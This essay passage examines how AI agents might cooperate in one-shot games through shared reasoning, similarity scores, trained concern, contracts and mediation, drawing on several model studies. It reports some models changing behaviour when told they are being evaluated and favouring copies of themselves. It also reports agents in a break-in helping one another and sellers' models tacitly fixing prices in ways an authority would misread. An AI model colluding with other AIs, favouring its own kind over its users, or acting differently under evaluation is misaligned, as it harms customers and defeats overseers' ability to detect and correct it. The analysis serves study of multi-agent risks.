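Two agents that run on the same model may make the same decision without reading or simulating each other. Suppose both are about to defect and get 0. One of them considers cooperating, and thinks that if it does, the other will do the same with probability *b*. Cooperating is then worth

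2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1,

which is more than 0 when *b* is above 1/3. The threshold is the same as for repetition because the trade is the same: the agent gives up 1 point for a chance of gaining 3.

The usual objection is that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting earns a point more whatever the other agent does. Philosophers call this position *causal decision theory*. Under the opposing position, *evidential decision theory*, an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose.

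Defenders of the evidential view can reply that two agents that think alike will both accept the objection or both reject it, and that they get 2 each if they reject it and 0 if they accept it. Critics can agree and still argue that each agent in the pair that rejects it would have got 3 by defecting, since the other cooperated. Understanding the game better won't settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on every payoff.

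In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 per cent. With the payoffs they used, the threshold was 50 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, on the grounds that defection is dominant. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100.

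Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes to the evidential view. If that continues, greater capability could increase this kind of cooperation.

Whether the partner is a copy doesn't seem to affect how much models cooperate. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* found that seven models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves whose choices did.

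*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of why such agents cooperate. Standard game theory treats a player's decision as independent of everyone else's. In the new theory, an *embedded agent* is uncertain about how it makes decisions, and it predicts its own actions as well as others'. If a partner has acted as the agent would have, the agent's own decision to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

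In an *embedded equilibrium*, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, each agent takes into account that if it changed its strategy, a similar agent might change too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defined the concept and includes an example in which two agents with the same initial beliefs end up cooperating.

Meulemans and colleagues report that agents built on large AI models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple dilemmas when they planned optimally. In CoopEval, models defected in single encounters, but they had seen no past behaviour from which to infer that a partner was similar to them. The causal objection applies to embedded agents too, because an agent can believe that its choice is linked to its partner's without its choice having any effect on its partner's.

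Even if an agent cannot choose differently from its copy, its owner can replace it with one that defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* addresses this problem by letting agents observe roughly how different they are. In one of its examples, each owner sets a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the observed difference is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two owners' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1.

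If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time, but the other agent detects the difference and cooperates only 90 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first owner gets 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9 instead of 2. Because lowering the threshold causes the other agent to defect more often, even an owner who strictly follows causal decision theory would keep it at 1.

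Cooperation based on similarity works only if the measure of similarity is meaningful, and current models are poor judges of that. Kundu and colleagues told models that a similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude responded to it as they did to meaningful scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

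Models also overestimated how alike they were. When the researchers compared models' answers to a very hard exam, the models differed so much that they almost always defected after seeing the resulting similarity scores. When the models judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they recovered 62 per cent of the gains from cooperation. Some of this cooperation is a new kind of strategic blindness, because the models are relying on a similarity that isn't there. A more capable model might notice the differences and defect.

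### Agents that care about others

An agent that cares enough about its partner will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, even if it understands the incentives. Developers can train such concern into a model, but they can't easily tell from its behaviour whether they have succeeded, because a selfish agent may also cooperate to earn favours later.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to separate the two motives. In their simulation, models earned credits to cover their running costs and shut down if they ran out. Each model chose between packages of work that gave different amounts to itself and to another model. In some runs, a model's future partners would see its choices, which gave a selfish model a reason to be generous.

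Claude Fable 5.1 valued other models' credits as highly as its own and would let itself be shut down to keep another model running. Its choices changed little when they were made public, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that it mostly wasn't cooperating for later gain. GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own only when that model was a continuation or copy of itself or had similar goals. It became more generous when its choices were public.

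The researchers also told models, in a few sentences, that they were in an evaluation that would run many times and that success meant the average number of credits a model obtained. GPT-5.6 Sol and a third model, GLM 5.3, then became much less cooperative, and Fable began to favour copies of itself. Perrault and Wilder stress that current models' attitudes are not very stable and may not carry over to other settings.

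Agents that care about others can keep cooperating when they fully understand the game, but competition may lead their owners to remove that concern. Suppose a share *p* of the agents in a market cooperate with everyone. A cooperator earns an average of 3*p* − 1 per encounter and a defector earns 3*p*. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain a point per encounter by removing the concern from its own agent, whatever the other owners did.

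A developer could prevent its users from removing the concern, but users could then switch to another developer. Tewolde argues for changing the interaction instead, because the operator of an open platform cannot count on every agent having the same moral instructions.

Concern for others may last longer if it is conditional. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), an agent that reasoned about other agents' minds and reciprocated did better than simpler strategies in a simulated evolutionary competition. But conditional cooperation still needs repeated dealings or visible records.

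### Who supplies it, who pays and who could misuse it

All of these foundations for cooperation need something that the agents can't create just by understanding the game, and most of them would also help sellers collude:

| Foundation | What someone must supply | Who bears the cost | Would it help sellers collude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A likely next meeting and a view of past moves | Both agents, if punishment starts | Yes, if they can see each other's prices |
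| Reputation | Reliable records that follow agents to new partners | The record keeper, and newcomers without a record | Yes, by exposing sellers that undercut |
| Mediation | A third party that keeps to its announced plan | The agents, which give up control and may pay a fee | Yes, through a shared pricing service |
| Contracts | Someone to check moves and collect payments | Defectors, and whoever pays for enforcement | Yes, if someone will enforce them |
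| Readable programs | Proof that the program shown is the one running | Owners, who give up secrecy | Yes, even without messages |
| Simulation | An accurate copy that can't recognise a test | The agent that pays for it, and the one whose secrets it reveals | Less, since a seller that foresees a high price can undercut it |
| Similarity | A sound measure of how alike the agents are | Agents that trust a wrong score | Yes, even without threats |
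| Trained concern | Developers and users who keep it in place | Owners whose agents meet defectors | Only if it favours other agents over customers |

In CoopEval's pricing game, "cooperation" means that both sellers charge 5, so the results are also evidence about collusion. The models achieved 6 per cent of the possible gain without any arrangement, 67 per cent with mediation and 71 per cent with contracts. After selection, they achieved 100 per cent with either mediation or contracts. The models saw anonymous actions and points instead of prices, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would knowingly fix prices.

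A contract would also keep the two sellers in the earlier pricing experiments cooperating. Either seller could raise its profit from 33.3 to 42.1 by cutting its price for a round. If it had agreed to pay its rival 10 for doing so, it would keep only 32.1 and have no reason to cut. The vending agents' truces broke down because they had no such penalty.

Concern for others can be dangerous if it covers only fellow agents. In the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some of the OpenAI agents involved appeared to give up their own chances of success to help the group. Perrault and Wilder say the public evidence can't show whether the agents cared about one another or just shared a goal.

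Contracts and mediators are easier to regulate because someone has to run them. A platform can enforce a contract to share computing time and refuse to enforce one that fixes prices. It has much less control over how similar the agents are, because sellers may buy the same model. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* found that among 276 pairs of models, those with more similar internal representations cooperated more.

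Two sellers could keep prices high without messages or threats if each expected the other to reason the same way. If an authority forced one seller to cut its price, the authority might see no retaliation from the other and conclude that the high price was a mistake, even though both sellers had chosen it deliberately.
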